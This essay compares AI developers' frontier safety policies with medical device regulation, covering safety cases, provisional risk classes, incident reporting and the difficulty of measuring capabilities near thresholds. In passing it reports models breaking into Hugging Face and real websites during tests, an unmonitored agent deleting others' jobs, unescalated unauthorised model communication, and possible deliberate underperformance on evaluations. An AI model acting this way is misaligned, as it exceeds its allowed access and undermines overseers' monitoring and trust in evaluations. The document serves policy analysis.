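The "strong argument" is one of the recommendations, and Anthropic promises to make one itself only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Otherwise it publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are not hard commitments, and publicly grades its progress toward them. Its Risk Reports describe the remaining danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it.

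Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to add safeguards and the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the best models.

The employee who led the rewrite also objected that the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers for the next generation of dangerous models. The employee saw no way to achieve that in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, and argued that an unreachable goal does little to motivate staff and pressures them to conclude that a model is below the threshold. A pause might also fail to convince anyone else to stop, because nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

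Critics replied that many people had understood the old policy as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready, and had relied on it. Several Anthropic employees had encouraged that understanding. The critics expect the company to invest less in precautions if it doesn't face a possible pause, and they fear that it can justify almost any release by pointing to a more reckless competitor. Some of them still thought it better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly than to break it later.

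The old promise was weaker than it looked because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, the 2025 policy already let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. But an exception that a company has to invoke in public still restrains it more than a plan it can revise.

Most of these criticisms are about losing the commitment, but a regime can keep the commitment while replacing levels with arguments. British regulations of 1992 require offshore energy operators to produce safety cases. The employee who led the rewrite wanted governments to adopt something inspired by the FDA, with developers free to choose how they show that the risk is low. The FDA can refuse a company that fails to show this. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments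 are good enough. Until they do, Anthropic can go ahead with an argument that falls short of its own recommendations.

### Levels and arguments at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has kept fixed levels, but it uses argument to decide whether a model has reached one. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded that Astra was, making it the first model OpenAI placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can discover security holes that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them. It needs the right tools and access, but no person has to direct it step by step.

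OpenAI could not work out everything it needed to do from the level alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused work on Astra in August and announced that it was rewriting its risk policy. Most of the policy dated from 2023, and OpenAI no longer thought it suited the systems the company was building. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains its more capable models by reinforcement learning, which takes about 20% more computing power.

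*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the year before, raises a related objection to the 2025 version, that its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. A developer could then meet the requirement for safeguards without showing how confident it was that they worked. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. This document combines risk tiers with a separate decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattack and weapons. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

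Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, supplemented the company's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, explains that a model reaching a tracked level gets a proportionate assessment and safeguards before it reaches a critical one. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes a broader risk assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

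| Company | Fixed in advance | Argued for each model or group of models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four threats, and ASL-3 protections for known weapons | Whether safeguards for future capabilities are enough, and whether benefits justify the risk |
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels | Whether a model has reached a level, and whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | What response is proportionate, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

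All three companies therefore use levels to decide when to look more closely and arguments to decide whether they have done enough. They differ mainly in how much they write down beforehand.

### What stops a weak argument from passing

People who write safety cases usually want them to succeed. Safety engineers call a case "paper safety" when it exists to confirm a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases could have this problem, because so many of them deal only with the decision to release a finished model.

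Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of decisions they made throughout its design, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. A developer who argues that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong is relying almost entirely on the testers. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training. For weapons risks, a developer might first consider what dangerous material the training data contain, then train the model to refuse related requests, then add safeguards for what gets through. At each stage, the developer would record what risk remains and who accepts it.

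They sketch such a case for two dangers: a model that helps with weapons and one that hides its real goals from its developers. The sketch relies on existing research for evidence and no company has tested it, so it cannot show that their method would catch weak arguments that other methods miss. Although they are committed supporters of safety cases, they also see a use for levels inside them, and suggest that the industry develop standards for parts of a case, modelled on safety integrity levels.

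Companies' published policies contain little that outsiders can use to check an argument. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found for every criterion would have scored 54%.

Some of the lowest scores were for measures against losing control of an AI system, which Stelling and colleagues call assurance processes. The median score was 6%. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for evidence that these measures would meet their thresholds. Only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged that such measures depend on assumptions, and it did not list the assumptions behind particular measures. Companies had therefore written least about the danger they have the least experience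 with, even though that is where they most need an argument.

The scores favor firm wording over good reasoning. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and they gave lower marks for phrases such as "may consider". A policy with precise thresholds in the wrong places could therefore score higher than a flexible one backed by excellent arguments. They also scored Anthropic's 2025 policy, which has since been rewritten. Their criticism of flexible wording still stands, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise to do whatever seems appropriate.

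Independent reviewers are the usual remedy. At Anthropic, staff look for weaknesses in each Risk Report, and at least 200 employees can read it without redactions. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy then decide whether the report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve if the report's case depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous.

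The policy requires outside review in two cases: when the trust asks for it, and when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusion. Anthropic aims to use outside reviewers more widely, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of its arguments. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no power to block a release. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its arguments were right.

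A developer could state beforehand what evidence would defeat its case. The robot's makers might agree to withdraw their case if any robot exceeded walking pace in a test, and an AI developer might agree to withdraw its case if outside testers got complete weapons instructions from its model within 200 hours. A reviewer would then need less expertise to see that the case had failed, and the developer would find it harder to explain away a bad result. Regulators could also set minimum evidence for the hazards they already understand and require an argument for everything else. Developers then could not argue their way out of tests that have caught real problems before.

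## Starting with a provisional class and correcting it from experience

Even a well-argued safety case covers only the dangers that its writers and reviewers thought of. Some harms appear only after thousands of people have used a product for years. People who favour provisional classes therefore treat the first class as a best guess. They would spend less effort on perfecting it and more on noticing when it is wrong and changing it quickly.

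Clinical trials can be too small to reveal rare harms, which is a reason to keep reviewing a device's safety class after it is in use. Suppose an implant causes a fatal clot in one patient in 1,000. A trial of 300 patients has only a 26% chance of including even one such death, and doctors might attribute a single death to bad luck. A trial would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including one. Once 50,000 people have received the implant, about 50 will have died from clots, enough to reveal a pattern if somebody is collecting the reports.

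Slow harms are even harder to detect in trials. If part of an implant takes eight years to wear out and gives no earlier sign, a trial would have to run for at least eight years to reveal the problem, however many patients it included. A regulator that insisted on knowing before sale would have to withhold the implant for those years from everyone it could help.

### What approval misses

Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues looked for early warning signs of recalls in 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that received premarket approval from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 68 of the devices (35%) had had a serious recall, and 20 (10%) had had a Class I recall, the most serious kind. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, whereas the main studies behind the approvals typically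 followed patients for six to nine months.

Few features that reviewers could see before approval were associated with later recalls. FDA "breakthrough" status and advisory committee meetings made no significant difference. Most exceptions were unsurprising. Class I recalls affected 23% of life-supporting devices and 4.5% of the rest, and were also more common among heart devices.

This is good evidence that approval leaves many faults undiscovered, but weak evidence on whether deeper review would help. All 193 devices had been through the FDA's strictest route, so there was no comparison group with lighter review. Reviewers had presumably also turned away devices with obvious problems, which would make the remaining ones hard to tell apart. With only 20 Class I recalls, the researchers could easily have missed a real warning sign. If half the devices shared a feature that doubled the risk,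 the study would detect it only about a third of the time.

Two of the findings point towards deeper review. About 72% of the recalls had causes that dated from before approval, most often in the design, which a deeper review might have caught. A third of the devices whose main study had no control group later had a Class I recall, compared with 6% of those with a control group treated at the same time. Better trials may catch more faults, although companies may also run uncontrolled trials mainly on devices that are already riskier.

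### How the FDA corrects a class

Reports of injuries and malfunctions usually provide the first warning. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, normally within 30 days. The reports can reveal an unexpected kind of harm, but not how common it is, because many cases go unreported and nobody knows exactly how many people have the device. Mooghali's team wants hospitals to record each device's unique identifier so that devices are easier to track.

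The FDA can order a manufacturer to run a follow-up study to find out how common a problem is. It can also require a study as a condition of approval. In Mooghali's data, 40% of devices with that condition had a serious recall, compared with 23% of the others. The agency may have picked out the riskier devices, or the studies may have uncovered more faults.

If a device proves dangerous, its maker usually recalls it voluntarily, by repairing it or taking it off the market. A recall deals with one company's product, while a reclassification order changes the requirements for every device of that type.

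Raising a class takes more work than recalling a product. The FDA has to publish a proposal with its evidence, convene an expert panel and consider public comments. To move a device type from Class II to Class III, it must show that the existing controls are not enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, while in a De Novo request it is on the company. Only ten of the 43 reclassifications the FDA lists from 2013 to 2025 were upward, and none of those ten came after 2021.

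### Transvaginal mesh

In pelvic organ prolapse, weakened tissue lets the bladder, womb or bowel drop and press into the vagina. Surgeons can repair it with stitches in the patient's own tissue or reinforce the repair with mesh. Surgical mesh, long used for hernias, was a Class II device, so companies could get 510(k) clearance for prolapse mesh, usually without a clinical trial. The FDA cleared the first mesh intended specifically for prolapse in 2002.

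In October 2008 the FDA warned doctors that it had received more than 1,000 reports in three years of complications from mesh used in operations for prolapse and urinary incontinence. It called these complications rare. In July 2011, after 2,874 more reports, it said that serious complications were not rare when mesh was placed through the vagina to repair prolapse. The mesh could wear through the vaginal wall and cause pain, bleeding and infection, and further surgery did not always fix these problems. There was also no clear evidence that mesh worked better than stitches. The FDA estimated that about 75,000 American women had this repair with mesh in 2010.

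An expert panel recommended Class III in September 2011. In January 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to run follow-up studies, and many stopped selling the mesh instead. The agency proposed Class III in 2014 and made it final in January 2016. Companies still selling mesh had until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval. Two applied and kept selling during the review. On 16 April 2019 the FDA ordered them to stop, because they had not shown that the mesh was safe and effective enough for approval.

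Three-year results from the follow-up studies came too late to affect that decision. In 2022 the FDA concluded that mesh had worked about as well as stitches, so women had taken on its additional risks for no additional benefit.

Most of the 17 years between first clearance and the end of sales came after the first warning. The warnings helped before the class changed, since several products had left the market by 2012. But regulators who rely on correcting a provisional class need to act much faster than this once they detect a problem.

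The harm was also foreseeable. In 2011 the FDA estimated from published studies that the mesh wore through the vaginal wall in about 10% of women within a year. At that rate, a trial of 100 women would have been expected to find about ten cases within a year. Mesh therefore shows how much harm a provisional class can allow even when a modest trial would have exposed the problem.

### Forty-three years in a temporary class

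The FDA was even slower to settle the class of the old high-risk device types that could use 510(k) clearance, such as DePuy's total hip. More than 170 of these types were on sale in 1976. According to *Medical device risk (re)classification* (Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues, 2023), 26 were still waiting for a final decision in 2009. The agency then set up a programme that took another ten years to clear the backlog.

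The FDA kept ten of the 26 types in the high-risk class and lowered ten to moderate risk. For the other six, it lowered the original type but created a new high-risk category for some related devices. So for 16 of the 26 types, at least some devices had been getting lighter review than the FDA finally decided they needed.

Automated external defibrillators, which restart the heart with an electric shock, were among the device types the FDA kept in Class III, its high-risk class. In the three years before that decision, more than 40 recalls had affected over two million of them. The FDA also put some pumps that support a failing heart in Class III, because it found that they differed significantly from the older pumps their makers had cited for clearance and that there was too little evidence that they were safe and effective.

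Mooghali and Rathi's team found no decision that relied on a new clinical study. Follow-up studies had been ordered for only two of the 26 device types. No one had systematically recorded how patients fared with the devices, so decades of use had given the agency less evidence than it should have.

A bad record did not always lead to a higher class either. The intra-aortic balloon pump, which helps the heart move blood, had 18 Class I recalls before the FDA lowered its class for some uses in 2013, and 69 more by 2023. Recalls depend on how many devices are in use and how closely people watch them, so the lower class may not have caused the increase. Even so, Mooghali and colleagues think the FDA should publicly justify lowering the class of any device type with Class I recalls. They suggest that it order a follow-up study at the same time and decide in advance which results would move the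 device back to Class III. The device could also be moved back if the manufacturer ran the study late.

### Staged release and regular reports for AI

AI developers can treat their first judgement of a model as provisional by releasing it in stages. They start with a few users or extra restrictions, and relax these limits as they learn more. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Only invited organisations could use it, while the public got Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version in September.

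Fable 5 started with a filter that blocked a very broad range of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so the company released the model and narrowed the filter afterwards. Starting with a strict filter makes correction easier, because a biologist whose harmless question is blocked will complain.

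Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are its main routine for correcting earlier judgements. Its policy requires each report to describe noteworthy cases in which safeguards differed from the previous report's account, and what this meant for the risk. Each report must also say whether decisions to use certain models internally between reports still seem reasonable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to reveal.

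Some laws set deadlines for reporting urgent problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

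Such deadlines speed up reporting only after a developer has noticed something, and only for events that count as incidents. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers to escape control in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A safeguard that stops working without known harm does not obviously fit any of these.

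### The safeguard gap that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic disclosed such a failure in its second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the disclosure. The company introduced stronger protections in May 2025, but until April 2026 its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages and answers with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the usual reviewers had nothing to look at.

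Anthropic still had the conversations and searched them with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to probe the model for weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

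Anthropic nevertheless raised its assessment of past risk. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, its first Risk Report rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low, but the report did not cover the contractors' platforms. Anthropic now rates the February risk as low, one step higher, and believes other gaps like this one are more likely than it had thought.

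Anthropic had already put its models in the stricter class in May 2025, but this did not prevent the error because the safeguards the class required were missing in one place. The company also corrected a rating rather than a class, so the correction by itself added no new requirements. But it did revise its estimate after a failure that had apparently hurt nobody, which is the only acceptable kind of experience to learn from when the dangers are this large.

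Experience can also lead a developer to change the threshold instead of the model's classification. Anthropic used to set its threshold for new kinds of weapons at models that could significantly help well-resourced groups. The threshold now covers only models that can replace scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but fall below the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should need much stronger reasons to change it when a model is about to cross.

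### When correction comes soon enough

A provisional class works when people can undo the harm and can detect it in time to stop it before it becomes severe. For a steady harm, the number of people hurt before a correction is roughly the number exposed each year, times each person's chance of injury, times the years the correction takes. If 20,000 people a year receive an implant that injures 2% of them, 400 people are injured if the correction takes one year and 4,000 if it takes ten.

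| Regime | Visible? | Reversible? | Slow compared with detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial safety functions | Faults and near misses are, if operators keep logs; accidents are too rare to learn much from | Faults are; an explosion is not | Usually, if someone checks the logs |
| Medical devices | Often, where registries track patients | Sometimes; removing an implant can cause more damage | Often, but regulators may take years to act |
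| AI models on a developer's own servers | Some errors are; secret misuse often is not | Safeguards are easy to change; stolen models and leaked knowledge are impossible to take back | For minor misuse, yes; for a weapon or a fast cyberattack, perhaps not |

Industrial operators can meet these conditions if they learn from small failures, such as a safety function that has to act more often than expected. But few companies go back to their original estimates, as Fearnley described.

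A provisional class suits medical devices best when a registry follows every patient and a faulty device is easy to stop using. A glucose meter is a better candidate than an implant because a patient can stop using one that gives wrong readings. Australia's joint registry detected the problem with DePuy's hip implant within a few years, but patients who already had one still needed another operation.

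AI developers can respond quickly. In another incident in April 2026, a few contractors had reached Anthropic models they were not supposed to use. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. In tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access about 141,000 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Thezvi points out that Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

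Failures that cause visible disruption are easier to catch. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company found out AI agents were working without monitoring on one sensitive group of computers when one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Staff may also see a warning and fail to pass it on. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication by its models in late May but nobody escalated it.

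A regulator cannot wait for the worst harms to occur before raising a model's class. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, for example, concerns events at least as bad as Covid-19. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download also has no way to recall the copies and add safeguards later. In these cases the provisional class has to start high. Experience can then justify lowering it, though failed safeguards or near misses can show that even the high class is not strict enough.

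Where a lower starting class is reasonable, it should expire after a fixed period. The devices of 1976 stayed in their temporary class for so long because nothing happened if the FDA failed to decide. If each type of device had moved automatically to full premarket approval after ten years, manufacturers would have had a reason to collect evidence, and they, instead of patients, would have borne the consequences of delay.

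## Whether a new AI capability can be measured well enough to place it

To put an AI model in a lower class, a developer has to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. People who set the class by estimating risk believe that careful tests can show this well enough to act on. People who would presume the higher class doubt it, because a test mainly shows the least that a model can do. A model that breaks into a practice network clearly has the skill, but one that fails may either lack it or have been tested with poor instructions, too little time or an unrepresentative network.

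Tests of an AI model are much less likely than tests of industrial equipment to cover what happens in real use. Engineers know roughly what demands a valve will face, whereas people who misuse a model try approaches that the testers never thought of and keep the ones that work.

### Why tests understate a model's abilities

A test result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. Testers who let it try 50 times have a 60% chance of seeing only failures, and may conclude that it can't solve the problem. An attacker who lets it try 500 times has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one success. In a log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests in 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several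 attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that these tests had greatly understated what the model could do.

Even a thorough test can use only the tools available at the time. In early 2026, Anthropic tested how much faster Claude Opus 4.6 could make a piece of low-level code run. The company's warning line was a 300-fold speed-up, which it considered equal to 40 hours of expert work. According to Anthropic's first Risk Report, the model reached 427-fold with a new scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. That was more than double its result with the standard setup, so the standard result must have been below 214-fold. Whether the model crossed the warning line therefore depended on its scaffold. Further training can have a similar effect, and anyone who steals a model can train it further.

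Testers may also choose tasks that don't measure the real threat. A developer worried about AI speeding up AI research might test whether a model can do a researcher's whole job. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Such systems would fail the developer's test but could still make research much faster.

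A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. Anthropic calls this the biggest challenge in its checks for harmful goals. The company thinks Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have deliberately underperformed on mathematics and programming, because it trained the model to do well on such tasks. It finds deliberate underperformance harder to rule out in tests of sabotage.

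Some tests make a model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers train heavily on such tasks, so progress on work that is harder to check may be slower. A developer who relies on these scores alone could place a model too high.

### When a model passes every test

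A test can distinguish between models only while some of them do badly on it. Suppose a developer has 100 problems, and its last four models solved 30, 70, 98 and 99 of them. The next model might be slightly better or ten times as capable, and it would score 99 or 100 either way. Evaluators call this saturation. The developer can no longer use a low score to argue that the model is safe. A perfect score does not show that the model is dangerous either, because the problems may be much easier than the dangerous task, so the test cannot distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

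METR's tests show how quickly this can happen. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. By November it had a harder set. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

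Longer tasks are expensive to make. To establish how long people take, a developer might pay two specialists to attempt each of 50 tasks. If each task takes a 40-hour week, they would need 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of one person's work. At the pace METR found, models would go from 27 hours to 40 in about two months.

### A threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic ran out of useful tests for its threshold for automated AI research. It set this threshold because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could bring on every other danger before anyone has prepared for it. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is probably related to automation.

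Dramatic acceleration has a numerical definition. For progress to qualify, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate of improvement must also be double the fastest that Anthropic saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

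In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, a developer normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year. The two gains multiply, so the models improve as if computing power had grown ninefold. Doubled progress means two normal years of improvement in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient that year, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

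Researchers would have to speed up even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as people's work. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in people's work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. The table applies this rule to Anthropic's example.

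| Speed-up in researchers' work | Speed-up in better algorithms | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

Cotra suggests that researchers may by now need to work about ten times as fast to double the rate of progress, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The assumptions are rough, but they show why a developer whose staff feel twice as productive is probably still far from doubled progress. Readers of the February version of the policy could take the threshold to mean doubled productivity or doubled progress, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress.

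### The February survey

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it still used an older threshold based on whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated most of its automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

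Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. On Cotra's assumptions, a 100% gain would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth. Staff also found that the model could not handle a week-long task with the usual ambiguities by itself. Even so, Anthropic described its position as a "gray zone" and expected that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

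When METR reviewed this assessment in May, it found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest available answer to the main question was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic could have reported the same result even if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%.

Five of the 16 did not choose it at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person with the others. METR saw no sign that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. Still, people may be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

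METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. This is a mixed result for people who favour measurement, because the classification was apparently right but some of the best evidence for it came only after Anthropic had released the model.

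### From July to November 2026

In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools bring it back up. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the slowdown and the help from AI might continue to cancel each other out. The threshold now depends on the actual pace of progress, which staff can observe. As a result, two companies with identical AI tools could be on different sides of the threshold if progress from other causes is slowing at only one of them.

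Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had concluded the pace had not yet doubled. Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A private version of the report, which METR could read, showed that the call was close. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

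METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold was 2 and the indicator was 1.97, so the models' classification depended on a difference of less than 2%, far smaller than the likely error.

On the same day, METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR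 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index in the table combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
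| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Every range in the table includes 2. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or its earlier scores may have been too low. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration is not real, because a test that understated the old models' abilities but measures the new ones accurately will exaggerate the improvement.

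METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these judgements.

Outsiders who test only released models might also reach a different answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models are consistent with a single sudden jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

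Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thought the results showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing early that month, the company had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

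Anthropic could meet the threshold even if its newest model, judged by itself, did not. The definition covers the pace of the whole company, which depends on many models and the people who use them. No model has to be able to replace the research staff, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. The definition also uses the word "expect", so the company can meet the threshold on the basis of a forecast. If progress is now 1.8 times the old rate and staff expect the next model to raise it to 2.3, the company meets the threshold today, although no model it has built has doubled the rate.

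This is a sensible way to write a threshold for something that takes months to prepare for. But the policy's requirement for outside review of some Risk Reports depends on a *model* having crossed the threshold, so Anthropic would have to decide whether a crossing based on future models triggers it.

The year's events suggest that evaluators can tell when a model is far below a threshold but struggle when it is close. METR could agree with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 despite the poor survey because everything else it knew supported the same conclusion. By the summer there was much more evidence, but it was still not enough to determine which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

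### Stronger tests and earlier warnings

Testers can reduce the error from weak elicitation by giving a model more attempts, better tools and extra training, and plotting its score against the effort. If the score levels off well before the largest budget, more effort of the same kind is unlikely to reveal much. If the score is still rising at that budget, it is only a minimum estimate of the model's capability. This method can't account for tools that nobody has invented yet, and it doesn't solve the problem of saturation.

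A developer can test for an easier ability that should appear before a dangerous one, rather than measure the dangerous one directly. Google DeepMind's tracked levels work this way, and Anthropic thinks it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research. Saturation is less of a problem with this approach because the developer can choose an ability that its tests still detect.

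However, faster progress shortens the warning. If the easier ability would normally appear 12 months before the dangerous one, doubling the rate of progress cuts the gap to six. Measurement also takes some of that time. METR published its finding about the models of 15 July nearly four months after that date. There might also be no warning. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

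A developer can recover some of that time by forecasting, because it can act on a trend before a test confirms it. But some recent forecasts were too low. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up were at least 1.5 times, then 1.7, then 1.9, all within about six weeks. A developer that publishes its forecasts with probabilities can at least find out whether they tend to be too low, and correct for it.

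### Trials with people

Human uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly assign people to attempt the task with or without the model, then compare how many succeed. This avoids the problem of interpreting a test score.

Small trials can easily miss an important effect. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. A trial with 25 people in each group would have at best about a one in six chance of detecting this doubling. For an 80% chance, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. OpenAI's biology quizzes for ChatGPT agent had the same limitation. Trials are also slow, and by the time researchers have recruited 400 people and analysed the results, the developer may have replaced the model.

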